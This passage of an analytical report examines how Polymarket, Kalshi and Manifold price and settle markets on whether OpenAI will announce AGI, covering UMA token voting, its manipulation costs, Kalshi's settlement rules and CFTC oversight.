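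That contrast doesn't prove that traders expected OpenAI to keep quiet about AGI, because many people who predict rapid progress on tests still expect AGI to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May. It asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

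*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the same survey gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Lee compared this definition with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it. Someone who accepts the 2050 date should put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 close to zero, even if FrontierMath is nearly solved.

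Some traders may have doubted the technology, which would lead them to give an AGI announcement a low chance even if they thought OpenAI was eager to make one. In April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, about one of the most famous problems in mathematics, stood at 3%. That market pays only if the first proof is OpenAI's, so its price does not estimate the chance that any AI would succeed.

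### Narrowing the range

An outside estimate of capability can rule out some combinations of beliefs. Since b can't be negative, a can't exceed P/c, where P is the price as a probability. Since a can't exceed 100%, b must be at least (P − c)/(1 − c).

In late March 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2031 was at 62%. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would pass the stronger tests by March 2029 and a 50% chance by February 2033. A straight line between those points gives about 36% by the end of 2030. If traders had accepted that estimate, they would have had to put b, the chance of a false claim if no company had AGI, at no less than (62 − 36)/64, or about 41%, even if they were certain that every company with AGI would announce it.

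For the weaker tests, the same calculation gives a 67% chance that a system will pass by the end of 2030. A price of 62% is then consistent with no false claims, provided that a company with such a system has a 93% chance of announcing AGI. Whether the price suggests that traders expect false claims therefore depends on which tests they have in mind, and Kalshi's rules don't specify any.

Near-term prices put an upper limit on the probability that OpenAI would announce AGI if it had a system that passed the weaker tests. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave roughly a 27% chance that some laboratory would pass those tests by the end of 2026. If OpenAI had such a system whenever any laboratory did, Kalshi's price of 5% would limit the probability of an announcement to at most 19%, which would mean that traders expected OpenAI to stay silent in most cases. Polymarket's price of 13% would allow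 up to 48%. If OpenAI had such a system in only half of those cases, both limits would double, and Polymarket's price could fit a company almost certain to announce AGI once it had it.

The best argument that prices follow capability is that serious companies rarely make false claims. OpenAI didn't claim AGI for GPT-5, despite enormous publicity, and no major laboratory made a claim that settled the broader Metaculus question for 2025. If OpenAI is very unlikely to claim AGI without having it, nobody should pay more for a Yes share than the chance that OpenAI will have AGI. A price of 44% for an announcement before 2030 would then imply at least a 44% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by that date. Some traders appear to think this way. In the comments on Manifold's 2025 question, one trader pointed out that OpenAI only had to claim AGI, but also doubted that its technology was really AGI.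 The same trader spent 500 mana on No, which lowered the price from 23% to 15%.

The best argument that prices follow incentives comes from Kalshi's successive deadlines. If capability were the main obstacle to an announcement, the chance of one should grow as models improve. The prices of 3 April imply a yearly chance of about 20% for the rest of 2026, then 13% in 2027 and 13% a year in 2028 and 2029. Le's average correction for overpriced longshots changes these figures to about 12%, 12% and 15%, which is still nearly flat. This pattern is easier to explain if traders think OpenAI might announce AGI in any year, depending on its circumstances. It could also arise if they think several years without AGI would show that the problem is harder than expected.

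Both arguments assume that traders had thought about the question. Someone who ignored all AI news and assumed a 15% chance of an announcement each year would have priced the three deadlines at 11%, 25% and 46%. Kalshi's prices were similar, at 15%, 26% and 44%.

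## How does Polymarket settle a disputed outcome?

When traders keep disputing the outcome of a question on Polymarket, holders of the UMA token vote to settle it, and many of these holders also bet on Polymarket. A trader who reads OpenAI's words correctly can still lose money if the voters read them differently. Gaining control of such a vote would probably cost millions of dollars, far more than anyone could have won on the AGI question at its size in June 2026. Traders have more reason to worry about a statement that honest voters could read either way.

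### From a proposal to a vote

UMA calls its system an "optimistic oracle" because it accepts a proposed answer as correct unless someone challenges it. A proposer chooses an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount, according to Polymarket. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. Traders disputed fewer than 1.5% of proposals, according to UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025).

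The first dispute opens a second round, in which someone has to propose an outcome again, rather than leaving the outcome to UMA's voters. If nobody disputes the new proposal within two hours, it settles the market. The voters still rule on the first proposal, but only to decide who loses a bond, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the software that connects UMA to Polymarket. In principle, the market could settle as Yes on Monday and the voters could reject the first Yes proposal on Thursday, without changing the payout.

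After a second dispute, the voters decide the market's outcome. Traders first have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on UMA's Discord server, and the vote takes about another 48 hours. Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days.

According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the winner of a dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's, so a successful challenge earns $375 and a failed one costs $750. Someone with no bet on the question should therefore challenge a proposal only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. A challenge can be worthwhile at lower odds for traders with money at stake. If a trader holds 1,000 No shares worth 87 cents each and someone wrongly proposes Yes, a successful challenge also saves her $870, so challenging is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above about 38%.

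By June 2026, the average trader in the AGI market had traded about $155 in total, a fifth of the bond required for a single dispute. Most No holders would have to rely on a wealthier trader to defend their bets within two hours.

### How token holders vote

To vote, holders must lock their UMA into the voting system, which is called "staking", and each staked token counts equally. They have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it, so nobody can copy a vote before the first deadline. Besides Yes and No, they can choose "too early", which keeps the question open, or in rare cases an even split, which pays 50 cents per share.

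An answer wins only if voters cast at least 5 million tokens in total and 65% of all staked tokens for that answer. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round. After four failed rounds, the vote can drop out of the system, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*.

Stakers earn about 17% a year in new tokens and lose 0.1% of their stake for every vote they miss or get wrong (UMA's *FAQs*). Those losses go to the voters who got it right. A "wrong" vote is one on the losing side, because nobody outside the vote checks the answer. UMA relies on what game theorists call a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. That answer is the truth when the question is who won the Super Bowl, but when the question is whether an interview amounts to an announcement, a voter has to guess how other voters will read it.

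The penalty also discourages voters who have a bet on the question from abstaining, because they lose the same 0.1% as those who vote wrongly. UMA originally set the penalty so that someone who missed every vote would lose roughly what they earned from staking. At a 17% annual return, about 170 missed votes would cancel a year's earnings. More than 1,150 Polymarket markets went to arbitration between January and mid-May 2026, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). If each led to a vote, voters faced about eight a day and couldn't afford to skip the ones they knew nothing about.

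### Fewer proposers, but the same voters

Since September 2025, Polymarket has limited who can propose an outcome in most of its markets. In *UMIP-189*, Poettcker (2025) asked UMA's token holders to approve a version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage. They approved it on 6 August, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. By November 2025, 177 addresses were approved to propose outcomes.

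Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, manages the default list of approved proposers. To qualify, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and a history of accuracy (UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*). Most markets accept proposals only from approved addresses (Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*), although Polymarket still tells users that "anyone" can propose an outcome. The AGI question opened almost eight weeks after this limit took effect, so the limit probably applies to it. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

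In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). But the voters' workload didn't stay down for long. By mid-May, 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026, more than in all of 2025, though Polymarket may have had many more markets by then. The first-month figures also compare only two months, so they can't separate the effect of the list from a change in the kinds of question that ended.

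OpenZeppelin's July 2026 audit covers Polymarket's newer contracts, which keep UMA's disputes and votes but let only an approved operator finalise a result. Polymarket's own administrator or arbitrator can also set a result directly, a power the auditors describe as a backstop for questions that get stuck. They also note that the software sets no limit on how long a question can remain unsettled. The AGI question predates the audit and may still run on the older contracts.

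Polymarket has not replaced UMA. In spring 2026, it was planning its own token, which might take over dispute resolution, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. But in late November, it still named UMA as the oracle for event questions and used an automated price feed only for bets on whether an asset's price would rise or fall. On 6 December, a question about bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's unknown inventor was in final review after traders had challenged two proposals to resolve it as Yes (EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

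### Changing the rules after trading begins

Polymarket can clarify a question by publishing "additional context" while people are trading on it. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, these clarifications appear with the market's rules, on X and on Discord, and at the top of the voters' discussion thread if the question goes to a vote.

Voters don't have to follow a clarification. *Bulletin Board* (Kehlmann and Golow, 2023), which introduced the clarification feature, told voters to consider an update unless it unreasonably changed the question. For example, in a market on whether Trump would win the 2024 election, the creator could specify that "Trump" meant Donald J. Trump, but voters should ignore an update telling them to choose Yes whoever won. Polymarket similarly says that a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent.

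In practice, clarifications nearly decide the vote. As of March 2025, UMA's voters had never gone against one. This is partly because voters lose tokens if they end up in the minority, and each voter sees the same prominent text and expects the others to follow it.

In some clarifications, Polymarket tells voters which outcome should win. In January 2025, it told them that a law banning TikTok had taken effect and that the market on a ban should therefore resolve to Yes. Many traders protested after losing a $120 million bet that the US wouldn't ban the app before May, according to Craig, a reporter at the cryptocurrency news site DL News. The clarification left voters little to decide, though it gave a reason based on events, unlike the Trump example that Kehlmann and Golow told voters to ignore.

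Traders may also buy shares under one version of the rules and have voters judge them under another. A 2026 market asked whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. It drew more than $60 million in trading and went to a token vote after traders challenged two proposals to settle it as No (The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle*). According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, one trader said he had lost $500,000, and the main complaint was that Polymarket had changed the rules after people had traded millions of dollars.

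The newsletter article *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* makes the same objection about the question of whether an Epstein suicide note had been released by 8 May 2026. UMA's voters overwhelmingly chose Yes, but they had later updates to consider as well as the rules that bettors had seen. Polymarket has very rarely promised not to issue any clarifications, as it did for "Was Biden senile?"

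### A minerals deal, a suit and a permanent peace

In March 2025, a $7 million market on a US-Ukraine minerals deal resolved to Yes, although the two governments had not officially agreed to one. Polymarket acknowledged on its Discord server that the result was unexpected and had come too soon. It refused refunds because it didn't consider the error a "market failure". Many users suspected that one very large UMA holder had swung the vote.

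Polymarket thought that nobody had yet confirmed a deal, so unclear wording doesn't explain this outcome well. Either the voters misjudged the evidence or some of them had another reason to choose Yes, though nobody has proved that they did. A similar mistake on the AGI question would be to pay out because newspapers reported that OpenAI was about to make an announcement.

The best-known dispute was over a market, with $242 million in trading, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June, he wore a black outfit that dozens of news organisations, including the BBC and *The New York Times*, described as a suit, according to Bankless. Others thought its style too unconventional to count.

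UMA's voters considered three times whether Zelensky had worn a suit. On proposals from 25 and 30 June, about 93% and 94% of the voting power chose "too early", meaning he hadn't worn one yet. After the deadline passed, 93% chose No, and the market settled on 8 July, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

Everyone could see what Zelensky had worn, so the market's wording caused the dispute. An identical market for May had resolved to No after he wore a similar outfit, which gave voters a precedent. Their decision also shows that they won't necessarily follow the headlines. On the AGI question, voters might likewise reject "credible reporting" of a claim if they read OpenAI's own words differently.

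Disputes can also attract trading. More than 57% of the trading in the suit market, or about $138 million, took place over six days after it should have settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Many of those traders were in effect betting on how UMA's voters would decide, since what Zelenskyy had worn was already known.

In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran also got stuck over its wording. Traders disagreed about whether the parties' interim agreement counted as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported on 15 June in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Nobody can know on the day of signing whether a peace will last, so "permanent" can only sensibly describe what the parties promise. An interim agreement doesn't seem to promise a permanent peace, but a trader could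 argue that it was the first stage of a permanent agreement. Traders could have a similar argument over "achieved AGI" if a company announced that it had reached an early form of AGI.

### Voting for your own bet

UMA lets people vote on questions they have bet on. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet, and in every case the vote matched the bet. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis that Chepkova summarises found such conflicts in about one in five disputes, though it linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. Chance can't explain the difference, because the margin of error in the Barron's sample is only about 12 percentage points either way. The two newspapers probably used different samples or different ways of matching voters to bettors.

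A vote that matches a bet doesn't prove dishonesty. Someone who sincerely thinks Zelensky's outfit wasn't a suit will buy No and vote No. To detect self-interest, a researcher would have to check whether voters with bets judged the same questions differently from voters without bets.

UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on contracts he held and told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He is right that traders often know a market's rules best, but courts find judges who are informed and have no stake in the case.

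Polymarket told Barron's that voters have strong financial reasons to vote correctly because they lose tokens when they don't. These losses are tiny compared with many bets. Barron's reported that UMA traded at 51 cents in May 2026. A voter with 10,000 tokens, worth $5,100, would lose about $5 by voting wrongly, so a $500 bet would outweigh the penalty. But her tokens would be far too few to change the result on their own.

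### What it would cost to capture a vote

An attacker who wanted to guarantee an outcome would need 65% of the staked tokens. About 18 to 20 million tokens took part in an average vote before UMA changed its system in 2023, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*. If 20 million are staked today, the attacker could buy 13 million of them from current voters. If those voters refused to sell, the attacker would have to stake about 37.1 million new tokens, because these would raise the total to 57.1 million.

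| Aim | Where the tokens come from | Tokens needed | Cost at 51 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the outcome | Current voters | 13 million | $6.6 million |
| Decide the outcome | Holders who haven't staked | 37.1 million | $18.9 million |
| Block any outcome | Current voters | Just over 7 million | $3.6 million |
| Block any outcome | Holders who haven't staked | 10.8 million | $5.5 million |

These figures are rough because the estimate of the stake is old and such large purchases would drive up the token's price. Existing holders wouldn't have to buy anything. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets hold more than 50% of the voting power, according to the *Journal*'s analysis. If they acted together, they could already block any result and would need at most another 15% to impose one.

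The 0.1% penalty wouldn't deter a successful attacker, because the winning side never pays it. If the attacker controlled 13 million tokens and the holders of the other 7 million voted honestly, the honest voters would lose 7,000 tokens, worth about $3,600, to the attacker.

UMA replies that an attacker who corrupted a result would destroy the value of his own tokens, because he has to lock them up for a week and their price would collapse before he could sell. Under UMA's voting rule, he would need only 65% of the staked tokens, although UMA writes that he would need 65% of all UMA tokens.

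Whether UMA's argument works depends on how far the token's price would fall after an attack. An attacker with 13 million tokens would lose $6.6 million if they became worthless, but only $660,000 if their price fell by 10%. His possible winnings depend on how much other traders still have at stake against him. If that were 5% of the $345 million traded on the Iran question, he could win about $17 million.

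The token's price would probably fall furthest after a plainly false result, such as naming the wrong winner of an election. After a vote on the meaning of "permanent" or "announces", many observers would think the result defensible, and corruption would be hard to prove. UMA's main protection is therefore weakest on the ambiguous questions that are most likely to reach its voters. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

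The AGI question was too small to justify such an attack in June 2026. It had about $9,100 in liquidity, and a Yes share cost 13 cents. Even if an attacker could have spent the full $9,100 at that price, they would have bought about 70,000 shares and made $61,000 from a false Yes. A holder of 13 million UMA tokens would have lost more than that if the token's price had fallen by half a cent.

The calculation could change during a dispute, as the late rush of bets in the suit market suggests. If traders bet $5 million against Yes while the vote was pending, the same holder could make a net profit unless the token lost about three-quarters of its value.

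### An ambiguous AGI statement, step by step

Suppose that OpenAI publishes a post calling its new model "AGI by most people's standards". Yes holders think OpenAI has announced AGI, while No holders think it has described other people's standards without adopting them.

At noon, an approved proposer deposits $750 and proposes Yes. A No holder has until 2 p.m. to find the post, decide that it doesn't qualify and deposit another $750 to dispute the proposal. If nobody does, Yes shares pay $1 without a UMA vote.

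If she disputes the proposal at 1 p.m., a second round opens. Nobody can correctly propose No in October, because OpenAI could still make a clear announcement by 31 December. Approved proposers might not make another proposal, and trading would then continue. But if one of them proposes Yes again at 4 p.m. and someone disputes it by 6 p.m., the question goes to a vote.

Both sides then argue on Discord, perhaps until Wednesday evening. Yes holders cite headlines that OpenAI has claimed AGI. No holders can point out that the 2025 question resolved to No despite Altman's weaker statement that year about knowing how to build AGI. A clarification from Polymarket, such as "a statement about how others define AGI does not qualify", would very likely settle the argument.

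Without a clarification, voters have to predict how other voters will read the sentence. They submit sealed votes by Thursday evening and reveal them by Friday. Suppose 20 million tokens are staked, and 11 million vote for Yes, 8 million vote for "too early" and 1 million don't vote. Yes has a majority of the votes but only 55% of the stake, which is not enough to settle the vote, so it moves to another round. If 14 million choose "too early", the Yes proposal fails and the question stays open. If 14 million choose Yes, the market pays out, and a post from OpenAI on Saturday saying it hadn't meant the sentence that way would come too late to change the result.

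Before the deadline, Yes holders need only one successful vote to win, so No holders have to defeat every attempt. If each vote had a 3% chance of wrongly producing a Yes, five independent votes would have a 14% chance of producing at least one wrong Yes. The limit on proposers reduces this risk, since people who keep making failed proposals risk losing their place on the list.

If no proposal succeeds by the end of the year, someone can propose No on 1 January 2027. Yes holders can dispute that too, and a week later UMA's voters could still be considering the holders' argument about a sentence from October.

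## How do Kalshi and Manifold settle theirs?

Kalshi's staff decide whether OpenAI has announced AGI, and a committee of three can take over hard cases. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides. Neither site holds a vote like UMA's. Kalshi can pay out an amount between zero and $1, so each side might get part of the money if OpenAI's statement is ambiguous.

### The parts of a Kalshi contract

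Kalshi builds every contract from the same few terms, which it defines in the rulebook attached to its *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024). The "underlying" is whatever the contract depends on, such as a statistic or an event. The "source agency" publishes it. The "payout criterion" lists the results for which Yes wins. In a contract on inflation, the underlying might be the consumer price index, the source agency the government bureau that calculates it, and the payout criterion any figure above 3%. Kalshi would settle that contract by checking the figure published online.

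Kalshi's short public rule for the OpenAI contract, as Solflare reproduces it, names OpenAI as the source but doesn't spell out the other terms. The full terms of a similar Kalshi contract, *MODELRELEASE*, better show how the exchange applies its definitions to an AI company. They are a template with blanks for an organisation, a model and a date. The underlying is "releases from" the organisation, which is also the source agency. If Kalshi wrote the AGI contract the same way, the underlying would be OpenAI's own statements.

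Under the template, a market expires early if the event happens early, and Kalshi normally settles it by the following day. Under those terms, if OpenAI announced AGI next spring, someone holding Yes for the 2030 deadline wouldn't have to wait until 2030 to be paid.

The template also lets Kalshi demand information from a trader, and order them to cut their position, once their possible losses on any one version of the contract exceed $25,000. Possible gains don't count toward this level, so a trader who bought Yes at 5 cents could hold 500,000 shares before reaching it and would make $475,000 if the shares paid out, although this market has too few sellers for anyone to buy that many.

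### Who decides, and who can object

After a contract expires, Kalshi compares the source's information with the contract's terms, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. An internal markets team makes the decision. Traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes this as a non-binding suggestion.

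Kalshi has an Outcome Review Committee for hard cases. Under the January 2025 rulebook, it has three members who serve one-year terms. At least two must be "public directors", board members who meet the exchange's test of independence. The committee must decide within 24 hours of starting a review, and its decision is final. Members can't deliberate or vote on a matter in which they have an interest, whereas UMA lets people vote on markets they have bet on.

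Only Kalshi can start a review of an outcome, and only before it has paid out. A trader who thinks the exchange mishandled an order can appeal to a compliance officer, who must answer within ten days, but the rules on outcomes include no such appeal for a trader who thinks Kalshi wrongly settled an OpenAI market. Underdog, a fantasy-sports company whose customers can trade Kalshi's contracts, says in its *Settlement Issues & Disputes* that it can't reverse a result either.

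If OpenAI called a new model "AGI by most people's standards", as in the invented post from the Polymarket example, an approved proposer on Polymarket could force a decision on whether the post counts by putting up $750. Kalshi's markets team could leave its contract open until the deadline, no matter how many requests Yes holders sent.

UMA's voters can answer "too early", but Kalshi allows only Yes or No, and a contract settles on the day the committee decides. Under a literal reading of these rules, the contract would settle as No if a review in October rejected the post, even though OpenAI could still make a clear announcement in December. Kalshi would probably avoid this by starting a review only if it was inclined towards Yes, or by waiting until the deadline had passed.

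### OpenAI as its own witness

Naming OpenAI as the source makes more sense in a contract on what it announces than in one on whether its systems have reached AGI. The latter would be absurd, because the company would be judging its own work. But OpenAI is the best authority on what it has published, and its website is easier to check than a reporter's account.

The arrangement still gives OpenAI some control over the evidence as well as the event. Suppose it publishes "We have built AGI" at 3 p.m. on a Monday and changes the text to "We are close to building AGI" at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Under the *MODELRELEASE* terms, Kalshi settles on what the source documents at expiry, normally 10 a.m. Eastern time, and ignores only later revisions. If Kalshi moved expiry to Tuesday at 10, OpenAI's site would show only the weaker sentence. A Yes holder could fairly reply that correcting an announcement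 doesn't undo it, but would need an archived copy of the page, which isn't the named source.

A claim that OpenAI never published would be even harder to settle. If *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors it had AGI, and OpenAI declined to comment, Kalshi would have no statement from its only source. Other Kalshi contracts allow for this. *AIPAUSE*, which covers whether a leading laboratory will pause AI development for safety reasons, names *The New York Times* as a source as well as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Including a newspaper is sensible because a laboratory might well keep a pause quiet.

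Kalshi's contract on the first device that OpenAI develops with the designer Jony Ive lists OpenAI, Ive, several news organisations and, separately, Sam Altman as sources. If Altman made a loose remark about AGI in an interview, a No holder in the AGI contract could argue from that list that Kalshi would have named him there too if it had wanted his word to count as well as OpenAI's. The argument isn't decisive, since a chief executive often speaks for the company anyway, but it makes a Yes based on an interview less likely.

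Kalshi can replace a source that becomes unavailable or unreliable with another that is objective and verifiable. If OpenAI denied making a statement that thousands of people had watched live, Kalshi, rather than traders, could decide that OpenAI was no longer a reliable source on what it had said and use a recording instead.

### Paying neither Yes nor No

When Kalshi can't determine whether an event meets the payout criterion, Rule 6.3 lets it pay both sides according to the last traded price. If that price was 40 cents, each Yes share pays 40 cents and each No share 60. If Kalshi considers the price unfair, the Outcome Review Committee chooses the split, and nobody can appeal. Kalshi told the CFTC in November 2024 that the rule was for "missing data or another contingency". An AGI statement that reasonable people read in opposite ways might count as such a contingency.

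Someone who had paid 95 cents for No when Yes cost 5 would then lose 35 cents a share, even though, on her reading, OpenAI had announced nothing.

The last price is also easy to move in a thin market. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 Yes shares, the last trade was at 40 cents, and the cheapest Yes share on offer costs 60 cents. Buying that one share would raise the last price by 20 cents and her payout by $2,000. Kalshi bans trades intended to create a false price. The committee could discard this one, but it would have to notice the trade and then decide what the fair price had been.

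Kalshi's best-known settlement dispute involved a similar payment. On 28 February 2026, strikes by Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi's contract on whether he would leave office had nearly $55 million in trading, according to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi faces Iran market backlash*. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts the volume at $21.7 million, perhaps because it counts only one deadline.

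Kalshi's contract made an exception for a leader who leaves office "solely because they have died". In that case, Kalshi would settle at the last price before the death, so that nobody profited from a killing. Many traders had expected Yes to pay $1 because Khamenei's death removed him from office. Kalshi instead used the price at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time, one minute before the strikes, according to Particle's *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute*.

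Kalshi had described the exception in two ways. TodayOnChain reported that the terms Kalshi filed with the CFTC referred to the last price before the death, while its website referred to the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". Trading continued after the death, and Yes had reached 68% and was still rising when Iranian state media confirmed it. Anyone who relied on the website could have expected much more than Kalshi paid.

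Kalshi refunded fees and net losses, at a cost of $2.2 million. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that no trader had lost money, though some traders posted what they said was proof of losses. The contract didn't require the refunds, and Kalshi paid them after a public outcry. An AGI contract with a few thousand dollars at stake would be unlikely to cause such an outcry.

The OpenAI contract has a similar mismatch between the "claim" in its certified title and the announcement the published rule requires. Kalshi followed the filed terms in the Khamenei case, so a Yes holder whose argument depends on a loose remark has reason to look for the full filing before relying on the website.

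Other venues treated Khamenei's death as an ordinary departure. According to Breen, PredictIt's contract on whether he would vacate office settled as Yes, and Gemini's contracts on whether he would remain in office settled as No. Polymarket traders disputed whether there had been a "consensus of credible reporting" before midnight. Polymarket's AGI question uses the same phrase.

Kalshi added its approach to deaths to Rule 6.3, effective 17 March 2026. According to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, the exchange can also use an earlier price if the circumstances leading to the death had already affected trading. This addition doesn't apply to contracts about companies, but Kalshi's older power to use the last price does.

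Kalshi traders bet millions of dollars on who would perform at the Super Bowl, then disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed", according to *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. As with Zelensky's suit, everyone could see her appearance, and the dispute was over what the word meant. Traders could disagree about the verb "announced" in the same way.

### Listing a contract without approval

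The CFTC's Regulation 40.2 allows exchanges to self-certify contracts, so no official had to approve the wording of the AGI contracts before people could trade them. In Kalshi's standard form, "the Exchange certifies" that a contract complies with the law, based on its own analysis. Self-certification lets an exchange list a question while people still care about the answer, but vague wording may not be seriously tested until money depends on it.

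In 2026 CFTC staff objected to how exchanges were using self-certification. Some were filing broad templates that combined many possible contracts with different settlement sources, according to *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts*, a summary of the 24 July advisory by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Staff couldn't tell whether each version met the disclosure rules. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) reported that they also couldn't tell whether the exchange had properly evaluated the data sources for every contract it meant to list. Exchanges may still certify closely related contracts as a class.

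*MODELRELEASE* looks like the kind of filing staff had in mind, because its source depends on which company's name fills the blank. A large laboratory with a press office and a start-up with one social media account would differ greatly in quality as sources. The objection applies less to the OpenAI AGI contract, because its title leaves only the date open.

The CFTC's June 2026 proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, set out factors for deciding whether a contract on war, gaming or another listed activity is contrary to the public interest. They include threats to market integrity and the exchange's capacity to administer the contract, so a weak settlement source could count against a contract on a war. An AGI contract would face that test only if it involved a listed activity. The final rule, which the CFTC approved on 4 December, also concerns those activities,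 according to Newsroom America. For AGI contracts, the main safeguard is still the older requirement that exchanges list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Exchanges also certify their own compliance with that requirement.

CFTC staff issued another advisory on 12 August, on exchanges' programmes that reward people for trading or for keeping offers in the market. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had found deficiencies in filings for event contracts. Such rewards could make a thinly traded AGI market more active, but they don't affect who interprets OpenAI's words.

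Kalshi can also change a contract after people have bought it. Its emergency rule covers any circumstance that "may materially affect the performance" of a contract, and it allows Kalshi to change the terms in response. In October 2025, Kalshi used this power on election contracts that were already trading so that it could pay customers sooner. They had complained that they might wait months for their money after the winner was known. The change was reasonable, but if Kalshi can treat slow payment as an emergency, it could probably do the same with a disputed AGI announcement.

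The CFTC can block such changes. In July 2026, Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to force the closure of certain contracts that people had already bought. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and required Kalshi to honour open trades involving residents of Michigan. That order protected existing trades from cancellation. It would be a much bigger step for the agency to decide whether a blog post amounted to an announcement.

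### When Manifold's judge disappears

Manifold relies on a question's creator to resolve it to Yes or No. If the question has become impossible to judge, it can resolve to "N/A", which cancels it and returns the mana people bet. Moderators can take over a question if its creator abandons it.

Settling the question on whether OpenAI would "hint at" or claim AGI by the end of 2025 depended on its author more than most questions do. Only the author could judge what counted as a hint, and the author's account later disappeared.

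Traders on Manifold saw the problem at once. One asked who would resolve the question now. Another wanted the moderators to share their thinking in advance, because everyone was "betting on how some mod will interpret" what the author had meant. The moderator might have to guess what the author would have thought of the $100 billion profit test, which became public long after the question opened. Nobody could ask the author whether OpenAI's teasing posts about strawberries in 2024 would have counted as a hint. An answer would have given traders a precedent. The author had promised not to trade, but that promise didn't bind whoever took over.

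At one point in 2025, the market stood at 19%. That price combined a forecast about OpenAI with a forecast about a moderator's decision, and the two can't be separated from the price alone. For example, if traders saw an 8% chance of an obvious claim or hint, and otherwise a 12% chance that a moderator would accept something weaker, the price would be 8% + 92% × 12%, or about 19%.

Cancelling the question would have avoided the guesswork, but it would have been unfair. One trader had bet 500 mana on No when Yes stood at 25%, and would receive about 667 if the question resolved to No, but only the original 500 if it were cancelled. People who had bet on unlikely hints would get all their mana back, including those whose bets were about to lose.

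### Who judges, and what they stand to gain

| | Polymarket | Kalshi | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a hard case | Holders of UMA tokens | Kalshi's markets team or a committee of three | The question's author or a moderator |
| What the judge could gain | Winnings on their own bets, and small rewards for voting with the majority | Trading fees for the exchange, while committee members with an interest must stand aside | Reputation, and mana if they have bet |
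| How a trader can object before payment | Deposit a bond and dispute the proposal | Ask staff, who don't have to start a review | Argue in the comments or ask a moderator |
| What can happen after a final decision | No further appeal | No appeal within Kalshi, though the CFTC can act against the exchange | A moderator can correct a blatant error |
| Results other than Yes and No | An even split, in rare cases | The last traded price or a split that the committee chooses | Cancellation |

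Kalshi has the least direct interest in the outcome, because traders put up the full $1 between them and the exchange earns the same fees whichever side wins. But its January 2025 rulebook allows a sister company to trade on Kalshi for profit, and at least one Kalshi employee sits on both companies' boards. The sister company must keep its operations separate and can't see inside information about settlement, though if it held AGI contracts, their corporate group would gain or lose money depending on how Kalshi settled them.

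A Manifold author who has bet on their own question can settle it in favour of that bet, but they gain only play money and may lose the trust of people who would otherwise trade on their next question. Polymarket's judges can have far more at stake personally, although traders there can argue in public before a vote.

These differences would hardly matter if OpenAI posted "We have built AGI" on its website. If it instead claimed "AGI by most people's standards", Kalshi would probably give traders the most impartial judges of the three, provided it chose to convene them.

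## Did OpenAI's "AGI era" statement count as an announcement?

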